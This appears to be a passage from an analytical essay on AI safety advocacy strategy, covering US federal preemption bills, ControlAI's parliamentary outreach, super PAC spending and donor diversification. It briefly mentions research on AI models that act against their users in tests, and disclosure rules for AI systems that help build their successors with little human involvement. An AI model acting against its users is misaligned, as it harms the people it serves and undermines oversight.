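In the United States the status quo is mainly a set of state laws, and its value can change while an advocate waits. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission lacks that authority. But in the November elections Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues reported, so more states may now pass laws like those of New York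 and Illinois.

Preemption makes a federal offer hard to value because the same bill adds federal duties and removes state ones. Federal law already prevails where it directly conflicts with state law, but a preemption clause can also remove state laws that a company could easily obey alongside the federal one. If the state laws the bill removes are worth more than the federal duties it adds, *A* is lower than *S*, and the advocate should refuse no matter how small *q* is.

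The better law would need approval from many of the same people as the first. Trump will be president until January 2029, and in March his White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An advocate who values the better law at 70 should have in mind a text that Trump would sign, or one that two-thirds of each chamber would pass over his veto. Waiting for the next president may make a stricter law possible, but it also raises the chance that the law comes too late.

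Public opinion gives advocates some reason to expect better offers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the survey measured demand for regulation in general, whereas *q* is the chance that Congress passes a particular kind of law.

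### The June draft

Supporters of preemption failed twice in 2025, when they offered few federal protections in return. On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed preemption in exchange for more federal protections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and follow them, and licensed auditors would check whether they complied and whether the plans were good enough. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

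In exchange, states would lose for three years any law that specifically targeted the development of AI models. They would keep general laws, such as those on fraud, and laws on how people deploy and use AI. The federal system would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call.

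Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without such a standard would be a moratorium. The three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject in 2029. She called the draft an "opening bid" and asked researchers and campaigners for comments.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts earlier in the week the draft was released. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the floor under state AI laws into a ceiling. On the day of the release, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026), a Democratic group led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks. Lieu said it left out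 too many issues and promised that the commission would release its own framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also opposed the draft. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union echoed the federation's statement and summed up their response as "Hard no". The draft did include a provision for workers, which would have required employers announcing a mass layoff to estimate what share of the job losses was due to AI. But the unions saw the draft as a gift to the industry at the expense of workers' rights and children's safety, and they had not been asking for a lower risk of an AI catastrophe.

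On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the three-year freeze. Two days later, more than a hundred organisations sent another letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), which made the most detailed case against the trade. The letter supported several of the federal duties but argued that Congress could pass them at any time without giving up state powers in return.

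The letter also argued that rules on deploying AI could not be kept separate from rules on developing it. If a state forbids chatbots to explain how to build a bioweapon, companies have to train their models not to, and training is part of development. Companies could therefore challenge almost any rule about what an AI system may do. The letter cited a California bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted chatbots that put children at risk. Critics of that bill had already complained that it would make companies change how they train their models.

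The draft's savings clauses partly answer this. They exempted laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, and on anything that happens after a company releases a model. A court might well have upheld the California bill under them. But the letter pointed out that companies would not need to win such cases, because the cost of fighting them could deter states.

Suppose a case would bring a state's residents $10 million if the state won, costs $4 million to fight and has an 80% chance of success. It is worth bringing because the expected gain of $8 million exceeds the cost. If an argument about preemption doubles the cost to $8 million and lowers the chance of success to 70%, the expected gain falls to $7 million. A careful attorney general would then drop the case, even though she would probably win it.

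Some supporters of a federal law thought the draft would do more harm than good. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. Under the decision rule, he ranked *A* below *S*. He wanted to fix the draft, so his objection did not depend on expecting a friendlier Congress.

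### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only frontier AI, so it drops the provisions on layoffs. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

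The bill also gave the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

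This power would cover models that a company is still developing or using only internally, which Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act might not cover. But one sentence in the FRONTIER Act would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That appears to rule out the power that the Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security. An advocate who wanted both bills would have to notice this conflict, because it could disable much of the Kill Switch Act.

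The revision won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but offered to work on it with the sponsors. It endorsed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock now called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Encode, an AI safety group that had helped gather petitions against the June draft, said the new bill was meaningfully better but still had important problems. Trahan's office collected these reactions in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release that naturally favours praise.

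Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) acknowledged the improvements but still wanted major changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. It also objects that preemption would no longer end after three years but be permanent, and that it would start immediately, although a market in licensed auditors would take years to develop.

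If state laws lapse before federal ones take effect, the loss can take years to make up. Suppose the state laws provide 10 units of benefit a year, and the federal system will provide 20 but takes two years to start. If the state laws lapse at once, the total benefit will be lower than if they had stayed in place until the end of the fourth year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, suggested keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. In this example, that would remove the loss.

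The new bill was weaker than the draft in other ways too. It dropped the protection for whistleblowers and moved the work from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce without the $100 million a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that this would produce an unprepared and underpowered agency. A duty is worth less if the office is too weak to enforce it, so the July bill's narrower preemption does not by itself prove that it was the better offer.

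The House sent the bill to committee, where it had made no progress by September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, bipartisan Senate talks on a separate AI safety bill ran into trouble over how far the bill should go. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that this second bill was still the most likely route to a law in 2026.

### The elections and the November outline

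Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a third version, with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Companies would have to disclose work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and submit that work to audits. Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

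| | Great American AI Act, 4 June | FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Outline, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that would give way | Those aimed specifically at developing AI models | Duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| When preemption ends | After three years | No end date | No reported change |
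| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | No reported change |
| Who checks whether the plan is good enough | Licensed auditors, for all of these companies | Licensed auditors, but only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors |
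| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Reporting duties expanded |
| Emergency power over a model | None | Orders from the Commerce Department | No reported change |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No reported change |
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | New Under Secretary, no sum named | No reported change |

The first two columns follow the official summaries, except for the 72-hour deadline, which comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*. The November column follows press accounts of the outline because Trahan had not released the full text by the end of that month.

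A floor requires deciding which law is more protective. California's SB 53, for example, gives companies longer to report most incidents than the July bill would, but it protects whistleblowers and the July bill does not. A court that compared the laws as a whole would have to weigh faster reporting against whistleblower protection. If it compared them provision by provision, the July bill's deadline would replace California's, while California's whistleblower rules would stay in force. Comparing by provision keeps the most protection but leaves companies with a different mix of rules in each state.

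The companies wanted to escape that mixture. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonised national approach. In June the industry could accept federal audits in exchange for relief from state laws. The November outline keeps the audits but offers much less relief, so companies and the Republicans close to them have less reason to support it. Democrats will still need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature.

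The bill with better terms is therefore not always the better one to pursue. Suppose the July bill is worth 40, the November version 60 and the status quo 20. The November version would improve on the status quo by twice as much, so it is the better one to pursue only if its chance of becoming law is more than half that of the July bill. If the bill was passable because Obernolte's name was on it, losing him could cut its chance by more than half.

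### Whether holding out worked

The June critics can cite the later changes in terms as support for holding out. They objected that preemption was too broad, and the sponsors narrowed it seven weeks later. By November, Trahan was offering a federal floor, which they had also asked for. Anyone who had endorsed the June draft as the best available deal would have underestimated the terms offered later.

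In *The Flood*, written in July before the second version appeared, Leicht considers the same campaign a mistake that did lasting damage. He thinks the safety groups bet that growing concern about AI would keep improving the offers. They also bet on staying in the broad alliance that had beaten preemption in 2025, most of whose members would never trade state powers for rules on frontier AI. He considers both bets reasonable but damaging.

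Leicht's main concern is the effect on other legislators who were watching. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the movement about privacy, copyright or jobs might conclude that proposing a compromise brings attacks from the people it was meant to please. ARI's advertisements said little about the safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass.

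That admission changes the calculation. Suppose the draft had a 5% chance of passing with the safety groups' support and none without it, and that further talks were worth 35 points if it failed. Supporting a draft worth 40 points would then add 5% of the five-point difference, or 0.25 points. If opposing it raised the value of later talks by just one point, opposition would be about four times as valuable as support. If opposing it lowered their value by one point, it would do just as much damage. The dispute is therefore mostly about how the campaign affected later bargaining, not the merits of the June text.

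The July revision is the best evidence that criticism improved the terms, because it came before the election. The sponsors had invited comments, and they changed the clause that Public Knowledge had complained about. But Public Knowledge had also offered to help, and ARI's advertisements ran at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the sponsors were responding to the pressure, the advice or both. They may also have planned from the start to make concessions, as people who call a draft an opening bid often do.

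Other changes in July may have had different causes. OpenAI had just disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, and Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the breach when the bill came out. It could have made the sponsors more willing to include emergency orders, even if they had drafted them earlier. Anthropic's Mythos model had already changed attitudes in Washington in the spring.

The election makes the November change even harder to credit to the campaign. Trahan's party had just won control of the House, so she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. She might have switched to a floor even if every safety group had praised the June draft. The critics could reply that they kept the question open until the election, and that a preemption law passed in the autumn would have been hard to undo. This would be a strong argument if the draft had been close to passing,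 but it never reached a committee vote.

The record only partly supports Leicht's fear. Trahan produced two more versions after the advertisements, and the other four House members who had backed the draft in June sponsored the July bill. But nobody else had joined them by September, even though the bill had improved and several former critics had praised it. Other members may have stayed away because of the campaign, because their leaders disliked the subject, or because an election was close. Legislators who never proposed a compromise don't appear in the record, so interviews with congressional staff would be more informative than a list of sponsors.

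Neither strategy had produced a law by early December. Congress had passed none of the three versions, and on 2 December Keith still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The critics have better terms, but those terms are not law. If Congress passes the floor version in 2027, holding out will look wise, even though the election may be the main reason it passed. If Congress passes nothing before the next disaster, the June draft may look like a missed chance, although support from the safety groups would probably not have been enough to pass it.

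### The costs on each side

A group that refuses an offer can lose allies. Encode and ARI campaigned together in June, but by late July Encode called the new bill a step in the right direction while ARI was still asking for critical changes. This difference does little harm while both groups are asking for amendments, but it splits them when the bill reaches a vote and one has to oppose the other.

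Refusing a compromise can also damage a group's reputation with legislators who want to pass something. According to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, called it imperfect but said Congress needed something that could pass and get signed. If a group turns down every such bill, he and his colleagues may stop asking what the group thinks. Suppose the group loses 10 points of future influence as a result. In the first example, *q* would then have to exceed 60% instead of 40%.

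Delay is harmful if something goes wrong in the meantime. Opposing the June draft did not leave the country exposed in July, because no bill could have passed and taken effect within five weeks. The risk grows through 2027 if Congress still has not acted and AI systems keep improving. Someone who expects dangerous AI by 2028 should put the chance of a law coming too late well above 15%, while someone who expects it in the 2040s can almost ignore that possibility.

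Accepting an offer can mean giving up state powers that are hard to get back. Under the June draft, preemption would have lasted until December 2029. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, so they would have been suspended for nearly their first two years, with only the federal audits to replace them. A later Congress could also have extended preemption, and the companies would have had an incentive to ask for that. Under the July bill, the states would regain their powers only if Congress passed another law.

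A safety group that accepted preemption would also lose coalition partners. Unions and child-safety groups helped defeat preemption in 2025, and they care about many state laws unrelated to catastrophes. If a deal protected only against catastrophes, they would lose those laws in exchange for a benefit that went mostly to someone else's cause. Suppose breaking with them would set a safety group back 15 points in later fights. An offer worth 40 points is then worth only 25 to that group, and holding out is the better choice if *q* is above 10%.

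How much a deal damages the alliance depends on how it treats the partners' laws. The July bill left state rules on child safety, privacy and consumer protection in place, so a safety group could have supported it with less damage to the alliance than the June draft would have caused. The November floor would reduce the damage further. Concessions on preemption can therefore make an offer more valuable and also limit the harm to the alliance from accepting it.

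An advocate can reduce the downsides of refusing a compromise by saying what would change the answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation did some of this in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which sets out minimum conditions for a federal law. Legislators who read such a list know what to change, whereas an advertisement alone would only show them what to avoid. Publishing the conditions also commits the group to them, because if Congress meets them and the group still refuses, legislators have little reason to believe its next list.

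A group holding out can also decide in advance when to reconsider. If it expects the new Congress to produce a better deal, it could check by the summer of 2027 whether a Republican has sponsored the floor version, whether a Senate committee has taken it up, and whether the White House has threatened a veto. If all three signs are bad, *q* is lower than the group thought, and an offer closer to the July bill may be worth taking.

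## How the choice changes an organisation's theory of impact

When an organisation chooses a policy to advocate, it also chooses a *theory of impact*, the chain of causes by which it expects its work to change the outcome. A group that backs a federal audit bill needs lobbyists who know the committees, and it can measure its progress by counting votes. A group that wants an international halt may have no bill to count votes on for years, so it needs different staff and other measures of progress. Most AI policy advocacy relies on one of four theories of impact.

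| Theory of impact | Proposals it suits | Early sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a specified law | Modest bills that a present majority could accept | Sponsors from both parties and a committee vote | The bill has the same few sponsors a year later |
| Change what legislators believe | Strict measures that few legislators support yet | Legislators raise the danger unprompted | They sign a statement and never mention it again |
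| Have a bill ready for a policy window | Costly measures that need a shock to pass | Committee staff ask for the draft | An incident happens and nobody asks for it |
| Change who holds office | Measures that the present office-holders block | Candidates in other races take up the position | Candidates avoid the subject |

### Passing a specified law

To pass a law, an organisation drafts a text, finds a sponsor, gets the bill through committee, wins a vote in each chamber and secures a signature. A bill with an 80% chance of finding a sponsor, then a 50% chance in committee, a 40% chance of passing both chambers and a 60% chance of being signed has an overall chance of 9.6%, the product of the four. Work that adds ten percentage points to its chance in the two chambers raises this to 12%, while the same gain in finding a sponsor raises it only to 10.8%. Effort therefore helps most at the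 weakest step, but an organisation with many skilled drafters will be tempted to keep working on drafts instead.

Green-Lowe thinks the whole field makes this mistake. He ranks work by its distance from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators change those incentives directly. Advocates who persuade those officials are one step away, people who draft bills are two, commentators on other people's proposals are three, and authors of general papers on AI risk are four. A general paper helps only if somebody does the work at every step in between. He compares this to building houses, where a full-time surveyor is a good hire for a crew of 1,000 and a bad one for a crew of two.

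In his 2025 count of American AI governance staff, Green-Lowe found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, classing people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and those in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out civil servants, most professors, technical safety researchers and groups that only recruit or raise money.

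Some of Green-Lowe's choices pushed the ratio down, such as leaving out British institutes whose research Americans can use. But he also left out the ten staff of his own organisation, which was running out of money. If all ten were advocates, including them would cut the ratio to about 3.1. Counting people by job title misses the advocacy that researchers do, although he calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional. He did not publish his list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check whom he included. The count predates the 2026 elections, which brought much more money into AI politics.

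Even an accurate count would not show what the ratio should be. Advocates everywhere can use the same experiment, whereas the surveyor comparison assumes that research helps only the small crew nearby. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, agrees with Green-Lowe that the field needs more advocates, and would like at least as many advocates as researchers. Yet he uses one paper, on AI models that act against their users in tests, in all his presentations to policymakers. Such reuse is a reason to choose research that advocates can use, and it weakens the case for moving every researcher into lobbying.

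Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail to take to decision-makers. These are five of them.

| Policy | What existed in 2025 | What he found missing |
|---|---|---|
| A promise by AI companies to share extreme profits | A 2020 paper with possible profit brackets | Wording for a company's charter |
| An antitrust waiver so that rivals can agree on safety standards | A 2021 proposal | A letter for the Justice Department to sign |
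| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | Papers on its benefits | The minimum cover and the largest allowable deductible |
| Monitoring of AI chips | Technical papers and a Senate bill on tracking chips' location | The cost of each feature and the time needed to build it |
| A crisis hotline with China | A 2024 proposal | Who would staff it, and what to do if China did not answer |

An organisation that adopts one of these orphaned policies is unlikely to duplicate someone else's work, so if the policy passes, it deserves much of the credit. But some policies may be orphaned because advocates considered them and saw no way to get them adopted. For example, a company has little reason to promise away its future profits, however well someone words the clause. Green-Lowe did not rank the eleven policies by likelihood or impact, and he accepted that readers might find one or two of them unimpressive.

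### Changing what legislators believe

Strict proposals usually lack the votes to pass, so some of their supporters try to change legislators' beliefs first. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, calls its version of this approach the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff email legislators they have never met, explain the risk of extinction to those who reply, and ask them to sign a public statement. They then ask the signatories to speak out and act in parliament.

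In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, divides this work into attention, information, persuasion and action. He considers persuasion the easiest stage because legislators already care about staying alive. In his experience, most of them had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction.

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 British parliamentarians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three staff did the briefing. About 48.5% of legislators who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after one. At that rate, the campaign's roughly 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably signed before a briefing or without one.

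ControlAI also works in other countries. By March it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

The British statement is milder than ControlAI's own aim. It warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but calls only for the UK to keep an existing promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A legislator could sign it and still oppose a ban. A commenter on Alfour's article counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 people who had signed by February. He looked up five of them and found just one had spoken about superintelligence. He also noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots that same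 month.

Alfour replied that he was claiming only that policy experts had been wrong to tell ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction or superintelligence at all. The signatures support that claim. But another commenter argued that signing a vague statement takes much less persuasion than passing a law that costs companies a lot of money.

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. The campaign has begun to ask for more. In March, an MP who supports ControlAI proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input and co-sponsored by 11 MPs. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. As of early May, the Commons had not considered it.

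An assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI started without famous supporters or contacts in parliament, and recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, a small climate group. Passing a law takes more than recruiting parliamentarians. Friends of the Earth's campaign for the Climate Change Act of 2008 got 412 MPs to sign a motion, but it also had about 200,000 letter-writers and an alliance of more than 100 organisations. Support can also shrink, as it did when a network of environmentally minded Conservatives fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

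Segerie describes political will as a funnel in which each policymaker has to pass through several levels, from a first conversation about the danger to acting on it. Political will is the total across everyone who sets, enforces or explains policy. He counted 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and he put these discussions at the lowest two levels. Only about three members had reached level 3. His examples were Hawley, Sanders and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, who had all introduced bills.

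He also says the number grew from "a handful" in early 2023 to 40, doubling about every five and a half months. These figures are hard to reconcile, because growing from five to 40 takes only three doublings, or one every 13 months over the 40 months or so to mid-2026. If the number keeps doubling every 13 months, half of Congress will have discussed the subject in public by about the middle of 2029.

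Segerie doubts that one meeting changes much. He cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would raise support from 50% to about 53% if opinions followed a bell curve. ControlAI's results look far better, but signing a statement is different from changing an attitude. Legislators who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, and someone who has never heard of a danger has no settled view to overcome.

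Because one meeting does so little, Segerie wants policymakers to hear the same message several times from independent people, and he asks funders to stop treating this overlap as waste. His target is the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most. ControlAI's British staff each held about 40 meetings a year. At that rate, one person would need 100 years to meet 1,000 people four times each, or ten years to meet 100 people four times each. An organisation of ten could manage the smaller target, if those people agree to meet.

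Raising awareness can also backfire. Segerie cites an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that people who learn how powerful AI could be but don't hear what to do about it may join the race to build it. The founding of OpenAI is the usual example. Segerie thinks this danger is smaller now that advocates have many concrete requests. An organisation that works to change beliefs still needs at least one such request ready for a legislator who asks what to do next.

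### Having a bill ready

Other groups accept that a strict bill will fail in ordinary years and prepare it for a policy window. Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy (CAIP) worked mainly this way. It wrote model legislation, showed it to congressional staff and waited for a crisis, though it also asked Congress to pass the bill immediately.

Writing a bill forced CAIP to make practical decisions, such as which department would run the proposed regulator, a question staffers often asked. CAIP talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards institute, and learned that NIST did not want to enforce anything, so it chose a new office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024, and the FRONTIER Act would give similar work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. These similarities don't show whether CAIP influenced either proposal, a common problem for groups that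 produce text anyone may copy.

CAIP also shows how this theory can fail. Most of the large AI safety donors declined to fund it, and in 2025 Green-Lowe expected his staff to need new jobs soon. The break-ins that brought AI agents to Congress's attention happened about a year later. Suppose a window has a 10% chance of opening each year, and a group has a 20% chance of losing its funding at the end of each year. The chance that a window opens within five years is 41%, but the chance that one opens in that time while the group still exists is 29%. A donor who wants a bill ready for a crisis has to fund the group through years with no visible results.

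Legislators also have to understand an incident before they will take up a bill. Elmore argues that a warning changes people's minds only if it matches something they already believed would prove the danger, they can recognise it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step. When Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI's hacking abilities, for example, the ministerial advisers Segerie met took it as a story about cybersecurity, and some asked whether it was just hype. He says CeSIA made mistakes and responded too slowly. He now recommends that advocates state publicly which events they expect, so that they gain credibility if one happens.

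A group that has drafted a bill and is waiting for a chance to pass it depends on others having already changed legislators' beliefs. If nobody else is doing that in the committees that would handle the bill, the group should spend part of the wait briefing their members.

### Changing who holds office

When the people in power will not accept a proposal, an organisation can try to replace them. It finds candidates, spends money to help them win, and relies on the winners to get useful committee seats and spend some of their time on AI. American charities cannot endorse candidates, so this work needs a separate body, usually a super PAC. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates' campaigns.

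In 2026 both sides tested this theory in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Public First, a network of political committees that supports AI safety, spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, spent heavily to stop him. Leicht puts the sum spent for Bores at $19 million, but Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won.

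A single defeat is weak evidence about whether the money helped. Even if it had raised Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 35%, a large effect, he would still probably have lost. If he had won, he would have been one of 435 representatives. The main return on such spending is its effect on everyone else deciding whether to support AI rules.

Leicht thinks that effect was bad. He reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and that some candidates now refuse to engage with the subject because they fear an expensive fight. The operatives who ran the campaign can reasonably reply that if nobody had backed Bores, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation for ending the career of anyone who regulates AI, much as Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had become known for defeating its critics. Interviews with candidates who were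 not in the race could help settle which effect was larger.

Safety donors would struggle to win by outspending the other side. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that a former Trump aide had started a $100 million campaign for the midterms. A second industry-friendly group, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had pledged more than $100 million. Leicht suggests first getting politicians of every kind to care about AI safety, because spending on that achieves more than spending on a contested election. He thinks once a group has won over a few champions and found a message that suits them, extra spending on the same approach adds little.

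### Whether one organisation should mix demands

Each theory needs its own skills and contacts, so a small organisation loses a lot by mixing them. Suppose a theory needs four people before it produces anything, and each further person adds three percentage points to the chance of success. Ten people working on one theory have an 18% chance of success. If they split evenly between two theories, each theory has a 3% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%.

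Green-Lowe gives practical reasons to expect such fixed costs. Full-time advocates can practise their pitch many times and watch how politicians react, which a researcher who visits Washington twice a year cannot do. An office near the Capitol or a subscription to a database of staffers' contact details is good value only for a group that uses it every week. ControlAI's history suggests that choosing a single subject is not enough to improve results. It began with short campaigns on an international AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, then raised money to concentrate on superintelligence. It used traditional methods at first, and its staff found it hard to tell how much they were contributing. Alfour says results noticeably improved only once they adopted the Direct Institutional Plan.

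Trust is also a problem, which Elmore addresses by distinguishing the *inside game* from the *outside game*. Advocates who play the inside game work within the system they want to change, for example by drafting rules for officials or joining a company's safety team. Those who play the outside game put pressure on the system with protests, petitions and public campaigns. She argued in 2023 that people working on AI safety had almost entirely neglected the outside game.

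Elmore's model is the animal welfare movement. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated when the meat company Tyson Foods invested in a start-up growing meat from cells, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Tyson could deal with one group while feeling pressure from the other, and neither group had to both praise and condemn the company. Elmore adds that public campaigning attracts people with different talents, so it need not take staff away from research. She accepts that it might make AI a partisan issue, but expects that to happen anyway.

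Having two organisations works best when their demands would confuse people if they came from one. A single group cannot easily tell legislators both that an audit law would make AI safe and that only a halt would. But modest and strict demands can be compatible. ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence, yet it helped draft an amendment that would only create an emergency shutdown power. These aims are compatible because a government that cannot order a data centre to shut down could not enforce a ban on superintelligence either.

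An organisation of ten people should therefore usually pick one theory of impact and make only demands it can defend in the same meeting. It can leave the rest to others, provided somebody is doing it.

### Bets that fail together

Donors who fund several organisations have to consider how those organisations' chances of success are related. Suppose two organisations each have a 20% chance of getting a good law passed. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so the chance of at least one success is 36%. That chance is only 20% if the two always succeed or fail together.

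| How the two 20% bets are related | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Each can succeed only if the other fails | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 36% | 4% |
| Partly linked (a correlation of 0.5) | 28% | 12% |
| They stand or fall together | 20% | 20% |

Every row averages 0.4 successes, so correlation matters only if the value of one success depends on the other. If one good law would be enough, a donor should want the bets to be as independent as possible. If each law does its own good regardless of the other, correlation does not change the expected value. If both laws are needed, as when a halt works only if the United States and China each adopt it, the donor should prefer bets that succeed together. People who believe in a high threshold therefore have less reason to diversify than people who think any decent law would help.

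Leicht argues that American AI safety advocates make too few independent bets. In July he expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public, and some to spend the money on politics. They would find only a handful of advocacy groups, most of them committed to the broad alliance that had rejected the June draft. He wants independent groups that suit different politicians. A Republican outside the party mainstream might listen to a safety donor, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology would avoid the usual supporters of regulation, and a left-wing populist would refuse to deal with anyone tied to an AI company.

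Leicht also thinks a single cluster of groups is easy to attack, because opponents can describe it, raise money against it and cancel out its spending at a fraction of the cost. Many different groups would be harder to portray as one conspiracy. They would also quarrel more, which he welcomes because he thinks nobody has yet found the best policy or the best way to explain it.

New groups spread the risk only if they would fail for different reasons. Five organisations will tend to succeed or fail together if they share donors, a pollster and allies, or if they all need the same president to sign a federal bill. Work on state laws or in other countries might spread the risk more than another office in Washington.

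The same numbers can also support consolidation. Two independent groups, each with half the money and a 20% chance of success, have a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. One group would be the better choice if giving it all the money raised its chance to 40%. As Leicht presents the argument for consolidation, Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A donor who accepts that should back the existing alliance. Leicht replies that doubling the money behind the same strategy would raise its chances by much less than in this example, and the New York primary is some evidence for his view.

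Segerie makes a different case for unity. Industry lobbyists have an easier job because they all want less regulation, while safety groups bring different requests to summits. He points to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to demand a ban and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. He sees "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user may cross, as one possible shared demand, because more than 200 of the 1,534 submissions to a recent UN consultation on AI called for them.

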